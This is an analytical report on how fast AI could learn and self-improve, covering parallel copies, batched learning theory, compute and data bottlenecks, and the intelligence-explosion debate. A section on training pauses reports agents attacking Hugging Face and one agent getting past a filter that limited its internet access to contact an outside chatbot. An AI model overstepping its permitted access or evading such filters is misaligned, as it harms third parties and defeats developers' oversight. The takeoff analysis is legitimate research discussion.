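His assumption about pooling seems reasonable for short exchanges. A million copies at 500 tokens a minute produce 500 million tokens a minute. If the critical batch were 30 million tokens, as the fit by Zhang and colleagues suggests for a very large run, the model could take a step every 3.6 seconds without wasting much data. But that fit comes from models trained to predict text. Noise tends to be greater when a model has to work out which of its many actions earned a reward, which may allow larger batches.

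Longer tasks are a bigger problem. If a million copies each spend a day on one task before receiving a score, they all work from the same knowledge that day and can change their approach only once, at the end. A person doing the same tasks one per day would take 2,740 years and could change her approach after each result. The copies may learn much more from their one round than a person learns in a day, but it would be misleading to equate that round with 2,740 years of successive lessons.

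The estimate also assumes that the model learns as much as a human from the same amount of experience. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the 2,740 years it gains in one day are worth about 2.7 human years, which would still be very fast.

One reader objected to the phrase "human-equivalent" because people look for gaps in their own knowledge, while a model that answers customers' questions learns only from what they ask. Customers may also avoid the tasks it does badly, so it gets little practice where it needs it most. Developers can partly answer this objection by choosing tasks for the model themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning, but they then need enough varied tasks and a reliable way to score them.

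Steinhardt warned that simulated workers would still need to collect data from the world, which would take time and computing power. He expected the largest effect in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment. He thought much of AI research would also speed up, but people would still direct the work and evaluate the results.

### Measured speed-ups in AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings. It also tracks how much its models can speed up training code. But the company has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it attributes to AI.

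These results are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the remaining work took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another. The research would then take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require halving the total time. The actual time saved could be smaller if Claude's share ran alongside slower work, or larger if Claude also helped with the tasks that people lead.

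Much faster training code can have a modest effect on the pace of research for the same reason. If training takes up 40% of the time between an idea and a usable result, making training ten times as fast shortens that time by 36%, so the research moves about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers may also use the faster code to run larger experiments instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

Improvements to a leading developer's code can be much smaller. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent based on language models, discovered changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. That is valuable in a very expensive run, but it would save less than a day in a three-month run.

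### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu mainly study what happens if AI supplies almost unlimited researchers while the computing available for experiments stays the same. The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their tests more carefully and learn more from small ones. But a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may eventually have to run the large experiment.

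They describe research effort, F, with a formula that economists use for two inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing used for research, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ sets the weight of each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a lack of computing. If it is below 1, adding researchers increases research output only up to a limit set by the available computing.

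Let both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. With σ = 2, a hundred times as many researchers produce about 30 times the research effort. With σ = 0.5, they produce only 1.98 times as much, and no number of researchers could double the original effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The more strongly companies shift towards the cheaper input, the higher σ should be. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing can easily replace each other.

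An alternative calculation counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing. Computing became cheaper, but these experiments became more expensive because the models grew. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

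More efficient training doesn't necessarily remove this obstacle. If a discovery makes every run ten times as efficient, the developer can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But it can also train a model that is effectively ten times as large, and it can run no more experiments near that new size than it could near the old size before the discovery.

Both estimates use only 27 yearly observations, and the employee counts include people who do no research. The alternative has a more serious weakness because the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 relies on the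 same ratio, though less heavily, and doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

Later economic work has not resolved the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments as only one possible bottleneck. Progress could also stall because people still have to do some of the research, there is too little computing to run the AI researchers, or training the next model takes too much of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiments could hold back progress but models only how far AI labour can replace human labour, so its results can't show that there would be enough computing for experiments.

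The most useful missing evidence would show how reliably small experiments predict what works in large models. If the predictions are usually right, AI researchers could test many ideas in hours. If they are often wrong, some ideas will need a training run that lasts weeks, and ten such runs in sequence would take months even with plenty of computing power.

### When developers stop the machines

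People can also decide to interrupt training. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

In September an agent in another training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

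A two-week interruption of a three-month run lowers the duty cycle to about 0.85. This loss is small compared with the time people spend away from practice, but a developer waiting for new safeguards may not know how many weeks it will lose.

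## What sets the speed across the cases

In the seven cases so far, running many copies saved far more time than running without pause. The table has separate rows for Go and Dota 2, and uses one project to represent each of the other cases. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Case | Experience | Wall-clock time | Duty cycle | Speed factor | Copies | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
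| Go (AlphaGo Zero) | 4.9 million games, about 560 years | 3 days | 1 | 43 | about 1,600 | Number of machines |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | 45,000 years | 10 months | 0.6 | 0.5 | about 180,000 | Redesign, overlap between copies |
| Gran Turismo (GT Sophy) | 45,000 hours | about 10 days | about 1 | 1 | up to 200 | Redesign, tests with people |
| Walking in simulation (ANYmal) | 819 hours | under 20 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 4,096 | Errors on the real robot |
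| Grasping with real arms (Google, 2016) | 3,000 hours | 2 months | 0.15 to 0.34 | 1 | 6 to 14 | Hours of physical practice |
| Driving (Waymo) | 271 million driverless miles, about 1,200 years | 17 years | 0.23 in 2026 | 1 | about 4,000 in 2026 | Evidence about rare deaths |
| Laboratory work (Liverpool) | 688 experiments | 8 days | 0.9 | 1 | 16 per batch | Seven-hour rounds |
| Frontier language model | 10 trillion tokens or more, at least 57,000 years of reading | months | – | – | – | Steps in sequence, long tasks and experiments |

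Google's robot arms together gathered about 2 hours of practice per hour of wall-clock time, while OpenAI Five gathered about 90,000. Most of that difference comes from the number of copies. AlphaGo Zero is the only system in the table that ran faster than real time, and its 1,600 copies still contributed far more than its speed factor of 43. OpenAI Five and the walking robots ran slower than real time, so their gains over real time came entirely from running many copies.

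Compared with a person who practises 4 hours a day, GT Sophy multiplied its experience by 6 by never stopping and by another 200 by running copies. Google's arms gained at most a factor of 2 from longer hours and a factor of 6 to 14 from copies. The Liverpool robot gained a factor of 5.4 from longer hours and 16 from handling many samples at once. Waymo's cars each drive only about 5.5 hours a day, so nearly all of their advantage comes from the size of the fleet. The same calculation isn't possible for language models because the last row has gaps, but each training step processes millions of tokens at once, so parallel work must account for most of their advantage too.

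Adding machines saves less time the more a learner has to find out before it can choose its next trial. More machines would probably have let AlphaGo Zero finish sooner. They would have done little to shorten the Liverpool robot's seven-hour rounds, or to speed up work on GT Sophy, whose developers had to see how one version raced before they could design the next.

### Choosing among fixed options

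Suppose doctors want to compare two treatments on 10,000 patients, and each result takes six months. If they wait for each patient's result before treating the next, the study takes 5,000 years. If they treat everyone at once, it takes six months, but none of the patients in the study benefit from what the doctors learn.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, worked out how well a study can do with only a few rounds. Their method goes as follows:

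1. Split the first group of patients evenly between the two treatments.
2. Compare the results. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, give everyone from then on the better treatment.
3. Otherwise, split the next and larger group evenly, and compare again.
4. Give the last group whichever treatment has done better so far.

They measure the cost of a study by its regret, which is the number of patients who get the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse it is. If 60% of patients recover on one treatment and 50% on the other, putting 100 patients on the worse one costs ten recoveries on average. With T patients and M rounds, the regret in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to

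T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

The exponent is 1 for one round, 2/3 for two and 4/7 for three. It approaches 1/2, which is the best that even a fully sequential study can achieve. For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Rounds | Worst-case regret, relative to a fully sequential study | Time, at six months a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1 year |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2 years |
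| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 years |

The ratios are rough because the formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors, but three or four rounds clearly capture most of the benefit of 10,000 rounds. In general, a study of T patients needs about log log T rounds to come close to the sequential result. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 3.7 rounds for 10,000 patients. Squaring the number of patients, to 100 million, adds one round.

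A few rounds are enough because a large difference between the treatments shows up after a few patients. A small difference takes many more patients to detect, but each patient on the worse treatment loses little. The groups therefore start small and grow quickly. In the three-round study, the doctors would compare results after roughly 190 patients and again after about 2,700.

Perchet and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A study that tested people for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention would take 1.5 years with their group sizes. A standard algorithm that revises its choices more often could need 56 rounds, or 28 years. In simulations with normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 participants, five rounds led to lower regret than that algorithm's 50 or so. The algorithm usually did better in other simulations.

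*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any fixed number of options and proved that about log log T rounds are necessary and sufficient, apart from constant factors. Choosing the size of each group after seeing the earlier results hardly helps. If regret must also be low when the options differ enough to make the choice easy, closer to log T rounds are needed. For 10,000 patients, that is on the order of ten rounds, or five years in the example.

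The mathematics assumes that all the options exist at the start and that anyone can try any of them at any time. It also assumes that each option's average result stays the same and that one trial does not affect the next. A choice between known drugs or known recipes can come close to meeting these conditions. In the A-Lab, 30 of the 36 successful compounds came from recipes that the lab could have tried side by side. But the theory does not cover inventing a third treatment after the first two work poorly, which may take many more rounds than choosing between them.

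### How often copies need to share results

In the medical example, all the results go into one pool after each round. Copies that work separately for a long time waste some of their effort. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) considers k learners looking for the best of several options. If they share results only once, at the end, they can find it about √k times as fast as a single learner, and no method with that limit can do much better in general.

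A hundred learners would then be only 10 times as fast as one, a pooling efficiency of 0.1. Ten thousand would be 100 times as fast, an efficiency of 0.01. Some efficiency is lost because each learner keeps testing options that others have already found to be bad.

A few more exchanges recover nearly all of the k-fold speed-up. In Hillel and colleagues' method, after the first exchange the learners discard every option that is more than 1/2 worse than the best, after the second every option more than 1/4 worse, and so on. After seven exchanges, the remaining options are all within 1/128 of the best. If that is close enough, the learners get the full speed-up, apart from logarithmic factors. For this kind of problem, thousands of copies can be useful even if they rarely communicate.

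### When one stage leads to the next

Imagine a corridor with 60 doors. Each door has ten buttons, only one of which opens it, and a wrong press ends the attempt. A million copies can walk the corridor at the same time, but they can share what they learn only after all of them have finished.

In the first round, the million copies can try all 10⁶ combinations of buttons for the first six doors, and one copy gets through. In the next round, all the copies walk through those six doors and work on the next six. They need ten rounds to reach the end. With a thousand times as many copies, each round would open nine doors instead of six, but they would still need seven rounds. Finishing in a single round would take 10⁶⁰ copies.

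Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general limit of this kind. They count deployments, in which a developer fixes how the learner will behave, lets it gather a large batch of experience and only then updates it. In the hardest tasks, the number of deployments is at least roughly

H / log_d(N × H)

where H is the number of stages, N is the number of attempts per deployment and d measures the complexity of the task, much like the number of buttons on each door. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, multiplying the copies saves few rounds. The number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the number of stages.

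The copies must also behave differently. If every copy must follow the same fixed strategy, the limit rises to the order of d × H. In the corridor, a million identical copies would test only one new button per round and could need more than 500 rounds.

Huang and colleagues give an example from healthcare. If the first stage of a treatment fails, patients may refuse to continue, leaving doctors with too little data to improve the later stages. A similar difficulty arises in Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A beginner never sees the screen with most of the bricks gone, so it cannot learn what to do there.

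Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of result in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*. For a task with H stages that a learner attempts K times, about H + log log K rounds are enough for nearly the lowest possible regret. The log log K part is the same as in the medical study, and the H part arises because the learner has to reach each stage through the earlier ones. They also proved that at least about H / log_A(K) + log log K rounds are necessary, where A is the number of possible actions. For 60 stages, ten actions and a million attempts, the two formulas give 64 and 14 rounds, again ignoring constants.

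These limits apply to the worst case. In the corridor, a wrong press gives no hint about the right one, and opening one door reveals nothing about the next. If the correct buttons followed a pattern, a learner might notice it after a few doors and open the rest without a wrong press. Many real tasks have such patterns, and a learner may already know them from earlier training.

Huang and colleagues also assume that every attempt starts at the beginning. A developer who can start attempts at later stages removes much of the need to learn the stages in order. Sony AI did this when it placed GT Sophy behind an opponent on a long straight, and some Go programs begin some training games partway through. Demonstrations can also help by showing a robot the later stages of a task before it can reach them by itself.

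When rounds of learning have to happen in order, the total time depends on how long each round takes. Ten rounds of a simulated game might take minutes, while ten rounds of a medical treatment that takes six months to show results take five years.

### Skills that build on one another

The same reasoning applies to a learner that must learn many skills. Suppose a machine needs 60 skills and each takes a week of practice, however many copies practise it. If the skills are independent, the machine can learn them all in one week. If they form six separate chains of ten, with each skill building on the one before, it needs ten weeks. If all 60 form a single chain, it needs 60 weeks. The longest chain sets the minimum time, and extra copies can only help with skills outside that chain.

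The real length of the chain is often hard to determine. People usually learn skills in an order that suits human teachers and memory, and a machine may not need to follow it. AlphaGo Zero learned many advanced moves before it learned ladders, which human beginners learn early. So a machine won't necessarily need 60 rounds to learn what a textbook teaches in 60 chapters.

Some dependencies come from the task rather than the learner. A robot can't practise folding a shirt until it has hold of one, and a chemist can't test a compound that nobody has made. But someone could put the shirt in the robot's gripper, so that one copy practises folding while another practises picking up. The two skills would still need some practice together at the end, since the robot may pick up the shirt in a way that makes it hard to fold.

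### Splitting thirty years among copies

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) imagines that researchers have discovered the brain's learning algorithm and can run it on computer chips. Such a machine would presumably learn as much from an hour of experience as a person does. He asks how long it would take to train the machine on 30 years of experience, a whole human upbringing.

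Byrnes starts with researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that simulating a brain for 30 years would require about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about a tenth as many operations and lasted 14 days. If the brain's algorithm were as easy to spread over many chips as AlphaStar's training, simulating the 30 years would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than real time.

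Byrnes is not sure it would be that easy. A comparison based on how fast computers can pass messages suggests that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain even in real time. He still expects a much higher speed, partly because most connections in the brain are short, so their messages could stay within a single chip. He roughly estimates that this would cut the traffic between chips about a thousandfold.

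The 140 days are for a single learner that goes through all its experience in order. A reader replied that the speed of each copy hardly matters if a developer can run many of them. He argued that complicated tasks allow larger batches and therefore more copies. He cited an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 training steps with small batches but only 3,000 when each step used all the data. With unlimited chips it could train 39 times as fast, though the 3,000 steps would still have to run one after another.

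Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a developer makes ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. The question is whether the developer can then combine what they all learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn.

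Today's neural networks can do something like this, as OpenAI Five's copies did. But those copies returned to a shared network very often, whereas Byrnes's copies spend an hour apart. His imagined algorithm also may not work like a neural network. He notes that a biologist might call the merger impossible because brains did not evolve to do it. The reader objected that this is no evidence either way, because animals have no way to split and merge even if their learning algorithm would allow it.

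Byrnes agrees that parallel experience would probably help, but doubts that a developer could split up all 30 years. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before the more abstract parts of algebra. He is cautiously optimistic about merging copies that study very different subjects, if they merge and split again often enough. He doesn't know whether this would reduce the 30 years to 15, 5 or 2.

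A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If a fifth of the experience has to come in order and copies can share the rest perfectly, the time for N copies is

30 × (0.2 + 0.8 / N) years

Ten copies learning in real time would need 8.4 years, and adding more copies could not bring that below 6. At Byrnes's speed factor of 80, those 6 years become about four weeks. The learning that must happen in sequence would therefore limit a machine much more if it could learn only in real time than if it could learn from sped-up digital experience.

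The speed depends largely on what the machine has to experience. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough, with a little practice in the physical world at the end. He thinks it highly unlikely that the machine would need tens of thousands of hours with a real robot, one after another, which would take years.

He also expects that developers would need only one or two full-length training runs, along with many smaller experiments. Two runs in sequence would take 280 days. That estimate may be too low, since OpenAI Five and GT Sophy both needed repeated redesign. But Byrnes points out that developers could probably repair a partly trained model, as OpenAI did, instead of starting again.

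### Which tasks a machine can learn quickly

The table below sorts tasks by three properties. A task is simulable if all of it can run on a computer, either because it is already digital or because a simulator is accurate enough. It is parallel if running many trials at once can replace most of the successive rounds of trials. Feedback is quick if it arrives within minutes.

| Simulable | Parallel | Quick feedback | Example | What mainly sets the time |
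|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Learning Go | Computing power |
| Yes | No | Yes | A video game with levels that open one by one | Number of levels |
| Yes | Yes | No | Choosing the best of 50 programs that each run for 12 hours | A few runs |
| Yes | No | No | A series of large AI training runs, each based on the last | Number and length of runs |
| No | Yes | Yes | Learning to grasp objects | Number of robots |
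| No | Yes | No | Comparing two existing drugs by five-year survival | A few follow-up periods |
| No | No | Yes | Adjusting the only prototype of a machine | Hours of practice a day |
| No | No | No | Breeding plants over ten generations | Number of growing seasons |

Working without a pause makes the most difference for the single prototype. There are no copies to run and no simulator to speed up, so more practice has to come from longer hours. A machine that practises 24 hours a day instead of 4 gets six times as much practice. The plant breeder gains almost nothing from longer hours, because the plants grow at the same pace however long the breeder works.

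Some tasks fall between the categories. Gran Turismo runs on a computer, but only in real time, so learning it is closer in speed to learning grasping than to learning Go. Walking can mostly be simulated, but engineers still have to test the result on a real robot. Tasks can also move to a faster category. A good simulator could replace the single prototype, and a reliable early sign of survival could give the drug researchers an answer within months.

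Most projects contain several kinds of task, and the slowest can determine when the project is finished. For a self-driving car, the slowest task may be finding out how often it causes fatal crashes.

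## Whether AI could improve its software rapidly without new physical experience

Robot arms, cars and laboratories all have to wait for the physical world, and some sceptics conclude that AI in general must wait as well. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A learner becomes expert only by interacting with the world.
2. Interaction takes time, however fast the learner thinks.
3. In a rapid takeoff, AI would have to become expert in a great many things within months or less.
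4. So a rapid takeoff is impossible.

Sotala finds versions of this argument in Bill Hibbard's work and in a 2017 paper by Sebastian Benthall. Hibbard built on an earlier claim that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as on resources such as computing power. Buying more chips doesn't give a developer more knowledge. Hibbard concluded that explosive growth was unlikely, a more cautious claim than step 4.

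Go shows why step 4 doesn't follow. If playing a simulated game counts as interacting with the world, interaction can be extremely fast and premise 2 is false. If only physical experience counts, premise 1 is false, because AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any. The argument still holds for skills like plant breeding. The question is therefore how far AI could get on skills it can practise inside a computer.

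### Waiting for crystals to grow

The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked a mailing list what would limit how fast an intelligence could improve itself. He suggested seven factors: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answered him in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011).

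They accept that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but they think a clever experimenter can often avoid the wait. For example, an AI might find a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner than watching a silicon crystal grow.

Their main argument is that it would be odd if the supply of researchers and the pace of experiments limited science at the same point. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments are too slow. If more researchers would speed up science, then science has not yet reached the limit set by the pace of experiments.

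This is a good reason to expect some speed-up, but it doesn't show how much. Suppose a project takes three months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought instantly would finish in one month, four times as fast. To finish a thousand times as fast, it would also have to cut the month of experiments to about three hours. Loosemore and Goertzel say that a sufficiently advanced AI might produce a thousand years of science in one year, if experiments don't become a significant constraint.

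They also use the word "explosion" loosely enough that even a climb lasting a century would count. A sceptic about rapid takeoff could therefore accept most of their essay.

One reply to several of Sandberg's other factors is that an AI could always run on faster hardware. But designing faster chips requires a laboratory and physical experiments, which take time. An AI that improved only its software would avoid this delay, so later versions of the argument focus on software.

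### Feedback that already exists

Sotala replied to Hibbard that existing records and self-play can supply feedback without new interaction. He gave Facebook "likes" as an example of how much such records can reveal. Fairly crude statistical methods had used a person's likes to judge their personality slightly more accurately than their friends did.

He expected AI to master mathematics and software security largely without outside interaction. Existing theorem provers could check whether a step in a proof was valid but not whether it was worth taking, and he suggested that a learning system could supply the missing intuition.

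This part of his argument has held up well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, lists some recent results. AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. They have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. They did not need a laboratory for this work. But they took years to develop and learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the results don't show that AI could master such fields in days.

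Sotala thinks the need for new experiments in fields like physics may not matter, because an AI could concentrate on the fields it can learn fastest and might gain enough capability from those alone. AI research is an obvious candidate. An AI that became much better at it could then design systems that learn everything else more efficiently.

### Better software from the same data

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of computing hardware grows slowly. It is the version of rapid takeoff that depends least on the physical world. But language models learn from huge amounts of human data, so a shortage of data might stop it.

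Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues that a shortage of data would not stop AI from rapidly improving its software. Davidson starts from the point when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. He thinks data could significantly delay that point, but is less worried about what follows. He considers whether data could fall short in amount, quality, or coverage of the necessary skills.

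Davidson is least worried about the amount of data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so it does not require an ever-growing dataset. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. Some improvements work well only in larger training runs, and Davidson says this could prevent an intelligence explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of computing power, not data.

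Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers can currently improve their data by removing bad examples or paying experts for good ones. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have no one better to copy. It will have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one, or set itself harder tasks whose results a computer can check.

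Davidson thinks this will work, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but will be slower. Some of what looked like better algorithms may have been better data, so past progress may be a poor guide. But developers in many areas already use data close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect may be small.

### The paradigm tax

The coverage problem arises when AI invents something its training data doesn't cover. Today's models know a great deal about the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, because they learned about it from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no existing tutorials to learn from.

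A good human researcher might learn the new design from a single paper, but an AI with poor sample efficiency could not, even if it had written the paper. An AI that matched human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall behind them on techniques it invented. Davidson calls this loss of ability a paradigm tax.

Developers would have three ways to respond:

- They could have AI write a large, varied set of examples that use the new technique. This would cost computing, and artificial examples often teach a model less than human ones.
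- They could improve sample efficiency, so that fewer examples were enough.
- They could keep to familiar techniques. This would avoid the tax, but they might miss the best ideas.

All three make progress slower than it would be if AI understood its inventions immediately. Davidson expects the delay to be fairly small and says he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

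### Whether every stage slows equally

Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate because the obstacles would slow each stage by roughly the same proportion. At every stage, new techniques arrive without a body of human writing about them, and improvements beyond the best human data have to start from scratch. So if each stage would have been shorter than the last without these obstacles, it would still be shorter with them.

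The arithmetic is right if the proportion stays the same. Suppose that without data problems, the first stage would take 12 months and each later stage would take 30% less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if data problems make every stage 1.5 times as long, or if the slowdown grows by a factor of 1.5 at each stage. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Stage | No data problems (months) | Every stage 1.5 times as long (months) | Slowdown grows at each stage (months) |
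|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
| Total | 33 | 50 | 99 |

If the slowdown is the same at every stage, the five stages take about four years instead of three, and each is still shorter than the last. If it grows from stage to stage, they take more than eight years and progress gets slower.

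The slowdown might grow. AI's first inventions would probably resemble the Transformer, so much of the human writing would still be useful, but later ones could be less familiar. Checking the results could also become harder. A computer can check a proof quickly, but someone may have to carry out a research plan to find out whether it was good.

The paradigm tax could also shrink if each generation of AI writes better examples for the next. Davidson expects it to disappear once AI can learn new techniques from a few examples, in which case the slowdown would affect only the early stages.

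That depends on AI becoming much more sample-efficient. Davidson is optimistic because the human brain shows this is possible and because an intelligence explosion would allow developers to try many approaches at once. But he acknowledges that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become. His estimate of less than a twofold delay therefore rests on a judgement about future research rather than on measured progress.

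### Experience locked in researchers' heads

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks the delay would be much longer. According to the news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research itself requires skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and keeping enormous computing clusters running.

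Reed says better sample efficiency would not solve this, because much of the necessary data does not exist. Some of it is knowledge that experienced people have never written down, and some would have to come from studies nobody has done.

He imagines that every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of such recordings just to begin. The first attempt would then fail, and they would have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects many small delays like these to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

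This is the bound from sequential rounds, T ≥ R × L, applied to learning from people. If the developers needed four rounds of recording and training, and each round took six months, the work would take two years. More cameras would help only if the extra recordings reduced the number of rounds.

The TSMC example is weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion because one does not require AI to make chips. Recordings of experienced AI researchers would be more relevant, and AI companies already employ those researchers. The researchers can watch how an AI fails at research, ask a colleague what it should have done, and have it try again the same day.

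Parts of Reed's argument are also compatible with Davidson's. If AI lacks research judgement or cannot manage a large project, it may take longer to match human researchers. Davidson accepts that developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of research work. Gathering this data could then delay the start of an explosion by years without slowing it much once it began.

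Reed and Davidson mainly disagree about what happens afterwards. Reed doubts that even a very good automated researcher would be much use at inventing new paradigms, but Davidson's argument depends on AI inventing them and then learning to use them well.

The demand for experts gives Reed's view some support. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. For example, to build tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions, his company needs the few people who are exceptionally good at attacking AI systems. He thinks this could change, but warns that working too fast currently produces "slop".

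Some evidence also suggests that AI can learn research judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing research for years. Still, the models improved at one of the skills that Reed says take experience to learn.

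### How strong the feedback loop is now

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in computing or human labour. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Efficiency here means how little computing a model needs to reach a given ability. With their estimates, the calculation works like this:

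1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled, which gives a return to research of about 1. To keep up the pace, another tripling of efficiency must therefore lead to another tripling of research effort.
2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
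3. For 7 points to triple research effort, each point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect by looking at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

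At 9% per point, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.8, so the loop would not sustain itself. A rate of 15% per point would require the 16 points to have raised productivity more than ninefold.

The true figure may well be below 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of research. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

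The threshold is also uncertain, because the figure for the return to research comes partly from data up to 2024. If companies now put much more effort into research without a matching gain in efficiency, the return is lower and the gain needed per point is higher.

This calculation is some evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but it has little bearing on Davidson's scenario, which begins only when AI matches human researchers. A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion now could become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

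Progress could also accelerate briefly and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts where results are easy to check. They also think AI might improve rapidly at mathematics and programming but slowly at less tidy tasks. However, a narrow research system could discover a way to learn from fewer examples, which would help with those tasks too.

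### New concepts and reliable tests

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind say it is hard to tell whether obstacles such as a shortage of training data would halt progress for years or merely slow it. They think AI might be able to generate enough new data through simulation, practice and longer thinking, in which case a data shortage might only slow progress. They also point out that even a very fast digital researcher has to wait for its experiments, which may keep getting larger.

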